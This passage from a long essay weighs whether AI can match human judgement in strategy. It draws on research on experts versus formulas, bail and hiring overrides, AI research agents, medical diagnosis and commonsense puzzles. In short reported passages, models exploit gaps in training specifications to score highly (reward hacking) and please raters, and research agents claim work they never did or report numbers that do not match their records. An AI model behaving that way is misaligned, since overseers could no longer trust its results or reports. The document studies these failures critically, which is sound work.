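The assumption that only people can judge has become doubtful. Agrawal and colleagues made it in a footnote, where they said that an AI had no way to work out what people value beyond simple experiments in closed settings. Lindsay seems to have thought the question was open. Georgia Tech quoted Lindsay as asking "when are we going to automate judgment" and whether some components of it can never be automated.

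Language models can already do part of this work. If the importer asks one whether to move to the East Coast, it can suggest a third option, such as splitting the cargo between coasts. It can also list the people who would lose from each option, propose rough values for H, L and S, and point out that the managers have forgotten the staff who won't relocate. If the model accurately predicts what a thoughtful adviser would write about the payoffs, the managers get the payoff judgement, even though the model is technically still predicting text.

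An agent with access to company records can also infer payoffs from past decisions. Suppose it finds that the importer has twice turned down a cheaper terminal, giving up $1.5 million each time, and that the minutes mention loyalty to the current operator. The agent can infer that the relationship was worth at least $1.5 million to the company at the time. Agrawal and colleagues define prediction as filling in missing information, so inferring this payoff counts as prediction.

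The method fails when managers have never decided what they want, because the records then contain no answer. It can also mislead when circumstances change, since a company that valued loyalty in good years may not be able to afford it in a bad one. In those cases somebody has to choose the goal. A machine could propose one and argue for it well, but adopting a goal on behalf of a company or a country takes authority as well as skill. The economists' argument therefore mainly supports the standing version of the claim.

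The evidence on whether machines can choose good goals is mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. However, a model that does not outdo a leading scholar at choosing questions may still do it better than most researchers. Hall and Myers also cite other analyses in which AI has become better than human experts at judging which experiments are worth running.

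If machines do learn to judge payoffs cheaply, the analogy with bread and butter counts against Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion. Cheap bread helps a dairy sell butter, but not once the bakery makes butter too. Likewise, cheap prediction would stop raising the value of human judgement once machines could supply the judgement themselves.

### Theories that outrun the data

Strategy scholars have a different objection, about where new ideas come from. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg argue that AI is backward-looking because it learns from past data, while people form theories about what could be true and then act to produce new data. They regard the mismatch between what a person believes and what the existing evidence supports, which they call a "data-belief asymmetry", as the source of new knowledge.

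Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. By 1900, powered machines had failed to fly, and Otto Lilienthal, the best-known glider pilot of the time, had died in a crash in 1896. A system that extrapolated from this record would have advised against trying. Wilbur and Orville Wright believed flight was possible and had a theory of what it required, including a way for the pilot to control the craft. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published figures, they suspected the figures were wrong. They built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes, and flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903.

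A company that enters a market only after the data show it to be profitable will often find competitors already there. To enter early, its managers have to believe something that the data do not yet support, and then spend money finding out whether they are right.

Felin and Holweg add that people and machines learn very differently. They estimate that a language model of early 2024 was trained on about 13 trillion words or pieces of words, over 350,000 times the some 36.5 million words a child hears in its first five years. They take this as a sign that the human mind does something other than process large amounts of data.

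An argument that relies on famous successes leaves out how often human theorising fails. Believing more than the evidence supports also leads people to lose money. Inventors of perpetual motion machines made this mistake, as did the founders of most failed companies. The Wright brothers also believed more than the evidence supported, but they were right, and they had a test that could show them to be wrong.

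People are no longer the only ones who can form a theory and test it. An AI agent can propose an explanation, write a simulation, run it and revise the explanation. A model that only continues text may be backward-looking, but an agent that runs experiments also learns from data that did not exist during its training. Agents still cannot try out a merger, but managers cannot either.

The related paper *Mean Articulation Machines* bases the objection on how language models work. Models learn common patterns in their training text more thoroughly than rare ones, and they usually choose from the most likely next words. As a result, they are excellent at stating what people most often say about a subject, but this can be a popular falsehood, such as the belief that frightened ostriches bury their heads in the sand. Training on human ratings reduces such errors.

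Typical ideas are a handicap in strategy. The paper uses a well-known definition of competitive advantage, which requires a valuable strategy that no current or potential competitor is carrying out at the same time. A language model's first answer is likely to be one that many people have already written down, and rivals can ask the same model the same question. The paper accepts that language models are useful for most strategic work, including summaries and the application of standard frameworks, but argues that limits in their design currently prevent them from making strategic and scientific breakthroughs.

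AI's results in mathematics have since refuted the claim about science. Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI struggled with four-digit addition in 2023 but later took only 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Models' tendency to produce common text did not prevent this, partly because developers can reward them for correct answers, however unusual.

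Repetition also helps. If a model produces a particular idea only once in 10,000 attempts on average, the chance of it appearing at least once in 10,000 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. A proof checker can then pick it out from the rest. The same model could write 10,000 strategies for the importer, and one of them might be brilliant, but there is nothing like a proof checker to identify it.

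A company can also get an unusual answer from a model by supplying facts that are not public. A model given details of a rival's unhappy supplier, or a customer's plans for next year, will give different advice from one that has only what is on the internet. Much of the advantage would then come from the company's private information, as it often does for good human strategists.

The strategy scholar Felipe Csaszar is more hopeful because he thinks AI loosens the limits on managers' attention and memory. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, called people "boundedly rational" because they can consider only a little of the available information and a few of the possible actions. A manager might compare only two ports because there is no time to compare twenty. An AI system could read the labour contracts at all twenty, remember every past dispute, and notice that two of the contracts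 expire in the same week. Combining these known facts might lead to a new plan, because nobody had the time to put them together before.

Felin and Holweg list Csaszar and two colleagues among the scholars who argue that AI might take over strategic decision-making. They also quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice to "replace humans by algorithms whenever possible". Felin and Holweg agree that people are biased and process little information, but deny that strategy is mainly a matter of processing information.

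The two sides may be describing different failures. Sometimes a company misses an opportunity because nobody read the available facts, and AI should help a great deal with that. At other times the available facts are misleading and somebody has to work out why, as the Wrights did. Reading more of the record would have told them only that the published figures were widely accepted. Csaszar and colleagues have begun to study the question by having models and people forecast how well Kickstarter projects would do.

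### What training can reward

Another argument is based on how developers improve AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the developers' software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, where grading is quick, cheap and hard to game.

Strategic decisions give slow and noisy feedback. A company may need five years to learn whether a merger worked, and by then a recession or a new technology may have affected the results more than the merger did. Suppose one way of choosing mergers succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes nearly 400 mergers chosen each way. Few companies will make even 400 mergers in their history, though a model can attempt that many proofs in an afternoon.

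Defining success also takes a lot of work. Kruer (2026), in the personal blog post *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, points out that a theorem comes with an exact statement that mathematicians may have examined for decades. In most fields, somebody has to write the specification first. Kruer's example is processor design, where a typical project is said to have about three engineers specifying and testing for every one designing. If the specification has gaps, a model in training will find them and score highly without doing what its developers wanted.

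Developers have substitutes for real outcomes, but each has a weakness. They can train a model on business simulations, but it may learn to exploit flaws in the simulation. They can reward it for plans that experienced executives rate highly, but it may learn to please the executives even where their judgement is usually wrong. Forecasting questions with known answers give better feedback, though they train a model to predict outcomes more than to judge payoffs.

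This argument supports the claim about present methods. It gives no reason to think that a machine could never judge well, and it is compatible with skills learned on verifiable tasks carrying over to other tasks. For example, a model that has learned to check its assumptions when programming may also check them when working on a merger plan. The main dispute is over how much these skills carry over.

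In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, and they expect it to keep improving quickly there. But they see "a growing chasm" between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones.

All three took part in the study they cite as a first result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission. They gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, although the agents had done all the engineering without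 help.

The agents failed in ways that would matter to a strategist. They proposed research directions similar to the human authors' but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of fixing the design, and they finished with over half of their budget for running the model unused. The Wrights also had a discouraging result, but they responded by questioning the published figures and building a better test.

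Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The study also can't show that the gap is growing, since that would take results from at least two dates.

Other tests found similar weaknesses. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just invented. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents wrote 135 follow-ups to scientific papers, and scientists at US national laboratories set the conditions that each follow-up had to meet. No follow-up met all its conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that nobody had done or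 gave numbers that didn't match the records.

These tests cover research tasks, in which no rival reacts and no goals conflict, so they are only indirect evidence about strategy. They do test whether an agent can recognise a dead end and tell when its work is good enough. Both abilities are part of commonsense judgement, and an agent that lacks them will have trouble with a long strategic project.

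The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel looks at the same pattern of progress and expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought this was most of a decade away. The argument depends on AI becoming very good at AI research, which would compress years of progress into one and produce systems that are good at everything else, without anyone having to train a model on mergers.

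Patel expects this mainly because AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has learned to prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking profound new questions. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it even less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want to understand, whereas a company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which it can measure. Patel thinks someone with enough persistence and a wide enough knowledge of neighbouring fields could find many useful recipes.

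AI also appears to be speeding up the work already. Patel cites the evaluation organisation METR, which spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

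METR's finding concerns well-scoped tasks, so it is better evidence about the measurable part of AI research than about the rest. Kirgis and colleagues argue that much of the field isn't measurable, because researchers also have to choose which hypotheses to test and recognise when an approach has failed. The low scores that Owen and Bye found are a more direct problem for Patel, because the forecast relies on AI inventing better training techniques. But Patel's argument only requires enough of the research to be measurable, and persistence might make up for poor choices of what to try.

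Even then, the resulting systems would need to learn strategy from sparse and noisy feedback. Felin and Holweg's comparison with children partly supports Patel's argument here, although they meant it as evidence against machines. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, so there must be much more efficient ways to learn. If human or AI researchers found one, the shortage of mergers to learn from would matter much less.

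## How reliable human judgement has been

Most of the arguments so far are about whether machines could match human judgement, and they rest on the assumption that people judge well. Psychologists have spent decades testing that assumption, usually by comparing experts with very simple formulas. Their results are mainly relevant to the reliability version of the claim, which is that good human decision-makers judge more dependably than machines.

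### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a prediction from the facts of a case. An expert can study the facts and form an opinion, or a clerk can put them into a formula based on past cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether prisoners would break parole and how well students would do at university. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

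In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman describes a typical study comparing people's predictions with those of a formula. Counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes. They also had each student's school grades, scores on several aptitude tests and a personal statement. The formula used only the school grades and one aptitude test, yet it was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

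*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were clearly better in 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. More experienced experts did no better against the formula than less experienced ones, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. In most of the eight studies where the experts were clearly better, they had information that the formula lacked.

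These predictions are made repeatedly, so there were enough past cases to build a formula. Nobody has a comparable set of past wars or mergers. People also have to choose which facts go into a formula. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that if people pick the right facts, even a crude formula that gives each one the same weight predicts well. So the experts knew which facts mattered, which is part of commonsense judgement, but were poor at combining them into a prediction.

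### Political experts

Political forecasting is closer to strategy. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock began collecting predictions that could later be checked, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). By then 284 experts had made more than 80,000 forecasts over nearly two decades. The questions typically had three possible answers, for example that a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same.

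In Harford's summary, the specialists were "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". Simple rules, such as assuming a recent trend would continue, beat most of them. Experts forecasting outside their subject did about as well as the specialists. Events the experts called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not happen.

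Overconfidence explains how someone can know a great deal about a country and still forecast no better than a chimp. Forecasts are often scored by adding up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. A chimp that gives each of three possible outcomes a probability of 1/3 always scores 0.67. An expert who gives a favourite 80% and the others 10% each scores 0.06 when the favourite happens and 1.46 when it doesn't, and so needs to be right more than 57% of the time to beat the chimp. An expert this confident who is right half the time gets a worse score than the chimp, even though the chimp would be right only a third of the time if it picked a favourite at random.

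Experts who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds did better than those who explained everything by one big theory. Years of experience and public fame, which governments often look for in advisers, were poor guides to who would do well. Tetlock later ran the tournaments that identified the superforecasters.

Tetlock's study measured prediction, which is only part of a strategic decision. A foreign minister who forecasts badly might still decide well by keeping several options open and changing course quickly. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting experts' confident predictions, but weaker evidence about how well they weigh goals.

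### Noise

Human judgement is also inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test at an insurance company, where 48 underwriters priced the same made-up cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55% of the average of the two prices. For example, one underwriter might charge $9,500 and another $16,700 for the same customer, a difference of $7,200 around an average of $13,100.

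Noise, in this sense, is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. Bias is an error that the judgements share. The two add up in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a company's managers estimate the cost of moving to the East Coast. Their estimates are $1 million too high on average (the bias) and vary around that average with a standard deviation of $2 million (the noise). With amounts in millions of dollars, the average squared error is 1² + 2², or 5. Averaging the estimates of four managers who worked separately halves the noise, so the average squared error falls to 1² + 1², or 2. The bias stays at $1 million however many managers the company asks.

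A formula has no noise, because it always gives the same answer to the same facts. This helps explain why a formula that imitates an expert is often more accurate than the expert. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed this by fitting a formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinical psychologists. Language models don't automatically share this advantage. Their answers are partly random, and a small change in wording can change their advice, so they should be tested for noise just as the underwriters were.

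Nobody can measure noise in a single merger decision, because only one board makes it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that noise is still present, since a different board, or the same board on another day, might have decided differently. If they are right, part of what people call a leader's judgement is chance, because it depends on which leader happened to make the decision.

### Broken legs and the arithmetic of overrides

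Meehl also supplied the best argument for sometimes overruling a formula, in the story that gave broken-leg cues their name. A sociologist has an equation that gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick with the equation, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

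A broken leg justifies overruling the formula because it is easy to confirm and almost settles the question. Most facts that people want to overrule a formula for are weaker evidence, such as the professor looking tired at lunch. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many.

Suppose a rule chooses between two options and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A person overrides it 150 times. The rule was wrong in 60 of those cases and right in the other 90, so the person corrects 60 mistakes and makes 90 new ones. The number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 870.

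This person is much better than chance at spotting the rule's mistakes. The rule is wrong 10% of the time, so overriding 150 cases at random would catch only about 15 mistakes, and the person catches four times as many. But overrides raise the number of correct decisions only if the rule was wrong in more than half of them, and here it was wrong in 40%. If the person had overridden only the 40 clearest cases and been right in 30, the total would have risen to 920. A more accurate rule is harder to improve on because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions to spoil.

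Counting correct decisions ignores how much each mistake costs. In the earlier port example, moving the cargo cost $100,000, and a strike would have cost $500,000 if the cargo stayed put. A justified override therefore saves $400,000, while a needless one wastes $100,000. If all 150 overrides were decisions to move cargo, the 60 good ones would save $24 million and the 90 bad ones would waste $9 million. The company would be $15 million better off, even though the person was wrong more often than the rule. A person's overrides should have to beat a better-designed rule that already takes these costs into account.

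### Overrides in hiring and bail

People's overrides at work have mostly been more like the 150 than the 40. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for similar low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone.

These firms worried most about turnover, because the median worker stayed only 99 days and the first few weeks were paid training. Introducing the test increased new workers' tenure by about 25%. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the maximum possible number of exceptions.

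A manager whose exception rate was about 10 percentage points higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test didn't, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. When a firm hired a red applicant and then, in a later month, a green one whom the manager had passed over, the green workers stayed about 14% longer. The researchers found no sign that managers were giving up length of service for faster work, though they could measure output for only a quarter of the workers.

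Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. But the negative relationship held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs. These managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The researchers warn that discretion may be worth more in skilled work, and cite other research in which reviewers of scientific proposals recognised quality that applicants' CVs did not reveal. Choosing a chief executive is more like reviewing proposals than hiring for a call centre.

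Bail decisions have higher stakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. The judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

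A judge who rejects the algorithm's advice may disagree with its prediction or may have different values, such as caring more about a defendant's liberty. To separate these, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80% it rated safest. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done, but the courts assigned judges to cases almost at random, so they could estimate it from the results of more lenient judges.

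The judges' overrides of the algorithm increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, or about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing whom to override at random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the weaker ones and overrode the algorithm about as often, in similar-looking cases, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups seem to have differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm ignored. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. After another released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people, with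 no detectable improvement in safety.

Angelova and colleagues also ran a new version of Goldberg's experiment, using a model that predicted each group of judges' decisions from the facts in the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions. The better judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they were using relevant information the model didn't have.

Having more at stake did not make these judges more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges returned to their earlier behaviour soon after the vote. Brian Cantwell Smith's argument depends on the idea that people check their beliefs more carefully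 when they have something at stake, and this finding counts against that idea. However, a judge could worry about re-election without caring more about the defendants.

The bail study provides both the best support for the reliability version of the claim and the most serious problem with it. As the claim predicts, a minority of people can improve on a rule by noticing what it leaves out. But they looked much like their colleagues, and it took thousands of decisions with known outcomes to identify them. A company choosing someone to run its strategy doesn't have a record like that.

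The comparison also favours the judges in one way, because they could read much that the algorithm had no access to, such as a pretrial officer's notes about mental illness or threats to a victim. A language model can read such notes, so it too can look for unusual facts that justify overriding the risk score. Whether it would override the score too often, as most of the judges did, needs a separate test.

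### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein came to admire human intuition by studying people such as firefighters. In one of his best-known cases, a lieutenant felt something was wrong in a burning house and ordered the crew out shortly before the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement, and the lieutenant had noticed that the living room was too hot and too quiet for the small fire the crew could see.

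Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting people's mistakes, worked with Klein to find out why they disagreed about intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the signs a person sees to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right.

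Chess players meet both conditions, since the rules never change and opponents usually punish a bad move within a few turns. The firefighters mostly meet them too. The hiring managers had neither prompt feedback nor much contact with the people they hired. A bail judge may see thousands of cases but never learns what the detained defendants would have done if released.

Strategic decisions as a whole give people little chance to develop reliable intuition, because they are few and varied and their results are slow and unclear. Some parts of these decisions do allow it. After hundreds of negotiations, a chief executive may be good at sensing when the other side is about to walk away, and after years of weekly meetings may know which manager hides bad news. These skills are no reason to trust the same person's feeling that a merger will pay off.

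Machines do not necessarily judge better than people when the conditions are not met. Statistical formulas can beat people in irregular environments because they pick up weak patterns and apply them consistently, but they still need past cases. When there are hardly any, neither people nor formulas can learn much. A language model has been trained on accounts of far more mergers than any executive has experienced, but most of those accounts come from people who already knew the outcome.

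### Simple rules and deep uncertainty

Some researchers think the comparison with formulas treats human thinking unfairly. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people's rules of thumb, or heuristics, are often better than complex models when the future may not resemble the past. A model with many adjustable numbers fits past data closely, including chance patterns that won't recur. A simple rule ignores most of the data, so those patterns distort its predictions less.

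Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of choosing the best mix of investments from their past returns. A much simpler rule, called 1/N, is to divide the money equally among N investments. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) tested 14 optimising methods on seven sets of data, and none was consistently better than 1/N. They estimated that with 25 investments, the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N. The companies would also have to keep behaving in the same way throughout that time.

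Gigerenzer also cites a clothing retailer whose managers assumed that customers who had bought nothing for nine months would not buy again. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim (2008) found that this rule was right about 83% of the time, compared with 75% for a sophisticated statistical model.

These results favour simple rules over complex ones, but they don't favour people over machines, which can follow simple rules too. A spreadsheet can split money equally among N investments, and it won't panic and sell when the market falls. Judgement is still needed to choose a rule that suits the situation and to notice when it has stopped working. Someone has to see, for example, that the nine-month rule would fail for a shop that sells wedding dresses. Gigerenzer's evidence shows that good rules of thumb exist, but it shows less about how reliably managers choose them.

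The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, defend human reasoning more broadly in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that many important decisions have no right answer, and that any probabilities people give to the outcomes are made up because nobody can list everything that might happen. In their view, good decision-makers keep asking "what is going on here?", build a story that fits the facts, invite others to challenge it, and choose plans that would still work if the story were wrong.

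One of Kay and King's examples is the 2011 meeting at which Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. Advisers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from 95% to 40% or lower. Obama said it was fifty-fifty. Kay and King approve of this answer, which they take as an admission that nobody knew and that a decision was still necessary.

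Tetlock's evidence is a problem for Kay and King's stronger claim, that probabilities for one-off events are meaningless. If they were, no one could be consistently better at giving them, but some people are. The advisers' numbers could also have helped Obama. If the raid was worth the risk at any chance above 30%, every estimate of 40% or more supported it, and he didn't need to settle which was right. Kay and King's argument is stronger on where the question came from. Forecasters in a tournament are given a well-defined question, whereas Obama's staff had to notice an odd house with high walls and work out that it was worth asking who lived there.

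Kay and King's advice also works only if people follow it. Leaders sometimes invite criticism and keep a reserve in case they are wrong, but they also become attached to a story and promote people who agree with it. Famous successes, such as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to disbelieve a computer's warning of a missile attack, don't show how often people override a machine that was right. Kay and King are better at describing how good judgement works than at showing how common it is.

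### Diagnosis by asking questions

Most of the formulas that beat experts used facts that someone else had collected. Doctors have to decide which facts to collect, so medical diagnosis is a better test of the ability to see what matters. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reported a study of this ability. Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The agents start with little information, then question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible explanations before settling on one. The system also weighs the likely value of each test against its cost.

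In a test on 304 of the hardest cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine, Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83%, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. General doctors got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency cases, which were more typical, the tool scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

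The choice of doctors makes the gap on the hardest cases look larger than it is. As 박 notes, hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams of doctors, and the study compared the system with neither. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that the 21 doctors in an earlier version of the test could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, and got 19.9% right. Letting doctors look things up accounts for some of the improvement since then. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison because general doctors see patients like these, and the gap there was still 33 percentage points.

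EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the test was a simulation and did not establish whether patients would do better. A hospital study is planned. Overall accuracy also doesn't measure how dangerous the system's wrong answers were compared with the doctors'.

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on records of real emergency patients, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one patient whose records showed a history of lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. The model correctly suggested that lupus had inflamed the patient's heart. It had identified something close to a broken-leg cue, a fact in the patient's history that changes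 the whole diagnosis.

These results count against the reliability version, at least in medical diagnosis. They also weaken Larson's claim that machines can't do abduction, since diagnosing means inferring the best explanation for surprising symptoms. They apply only partly to strategy. A published case has an agreed answer, diseases follow much the same course in different patients, and a patient has no reason to mislead the doctor as a rival company would. The doctor also has a fixed goal, which is to find out what is wrong. Deciding whether a frail patient should have a risky operation would be closer to a strategic decision, since it means weighing a longer life against a more comfortable one.

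## Tests of everyday common sense

A system that diagnoses rare diseases better than doctors could still lack knowledge that most children have. Since the early 2010s, researchers have tested AI systems for such knowledge with short questions that people find easy. The scores are relevant to the versions of the claim about present methods and about reliability.

### Winograd schemas

A 1972 thesis by the computer scientist Terry Winograd includes the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. In 2010 Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, proposed using such pairs of sentences, called Winograd schemas, to test whether machines understand language. Because only one word changes, a shortcut that ignores that word, such as always choosing the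 nearest noun, gets one sentence of each pair wrong. Guessing scores 50%, while people should score close to 100%.

In a 2016 competition on Winograd schema puzzles, no program did much better than guessing. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score, 57.1%, to 2018. By November 2019 a language model had reached 90.1% after training on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar puzzles written by paid online workers. People score about 94% on WinoGrande, and GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short description, GPT-4 matched people at about 95%.

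*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which Morgenstern and another of the test's creators helped write, repeats Morgenstern's point that success on the test does not prove common sense. Critics had warned of this long before any machine passed, so the objection was not invented after the fact. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that the test would attract clever engineering tricks aimed at one narrow kind of sentence.

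### The car wash test

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to get washed. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, notes that people discussing the post soon connected it with the frame problem.

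Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, asked 53 of them the car wash question and made each choose between walking and driving. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 answered correctly on the first try and 42 chose walking. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 some of the time, and 33 never. The five were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and much cheaper model.

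Some correct answers were accidental. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving the first time, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them causes pollution. It made the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded that the user should walk.

Opper also had a polling company ask 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% chose driving. Some of the others may have tapped a button without reading, but this is unlikely to explain all the errors. Random taps would be right half the time, so 57% of participants would have had to answer at random to produce 28.5% wrong answers.

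Wunderlich compares this result with that of GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. But the 71.5% measures how many people were right, not how often each person would be. Someone who understands the question will probably answer it correctly again tomorrow, whereas a model whose answers vary from run to run can pass a company's trial and then fail in use.

In May 2026, Horrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* tried a similar question in ordinary chat apps, and 21 of 51 runs failed. Mistral's new default model did worse than the one it replaced. Some models were clearly still making the mistake, although Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge*, said that people could no longer reproduce it because models had learned the example. These tests predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and a correct answer from one of those would now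 be little evidence of common sense, because the question and its answer are widely available online.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

An older puzzle shows how misleading a learned example can be. Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does each brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also their sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed only the numbers of brothers and sisters and posed each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another.

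When Nezhurina and colleagues asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer as the question about the brother, the models did well whatever the numbers. They could do the arithmetic, but did not reliably work out that the question about the brother required counting all the girls.

Nezhurina and colleagues published the puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the next month, solved nearly every version but did badly on a closely related puzzle that the researchers had not yet published. To test whether training on the original puzzle could explain this gap, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of it. The model's accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original but stayed low on the related puzzle.

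Models that reason at length before answering did better, though not always well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on a set of competition maths problems but 59% on a version of the Alice puzzle about her friends. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the newer puzzles, and their scores varied much less. All these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. With newer models too, however, scores on a famous test question can rise without any improvement in general skill.

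### Scores of current models

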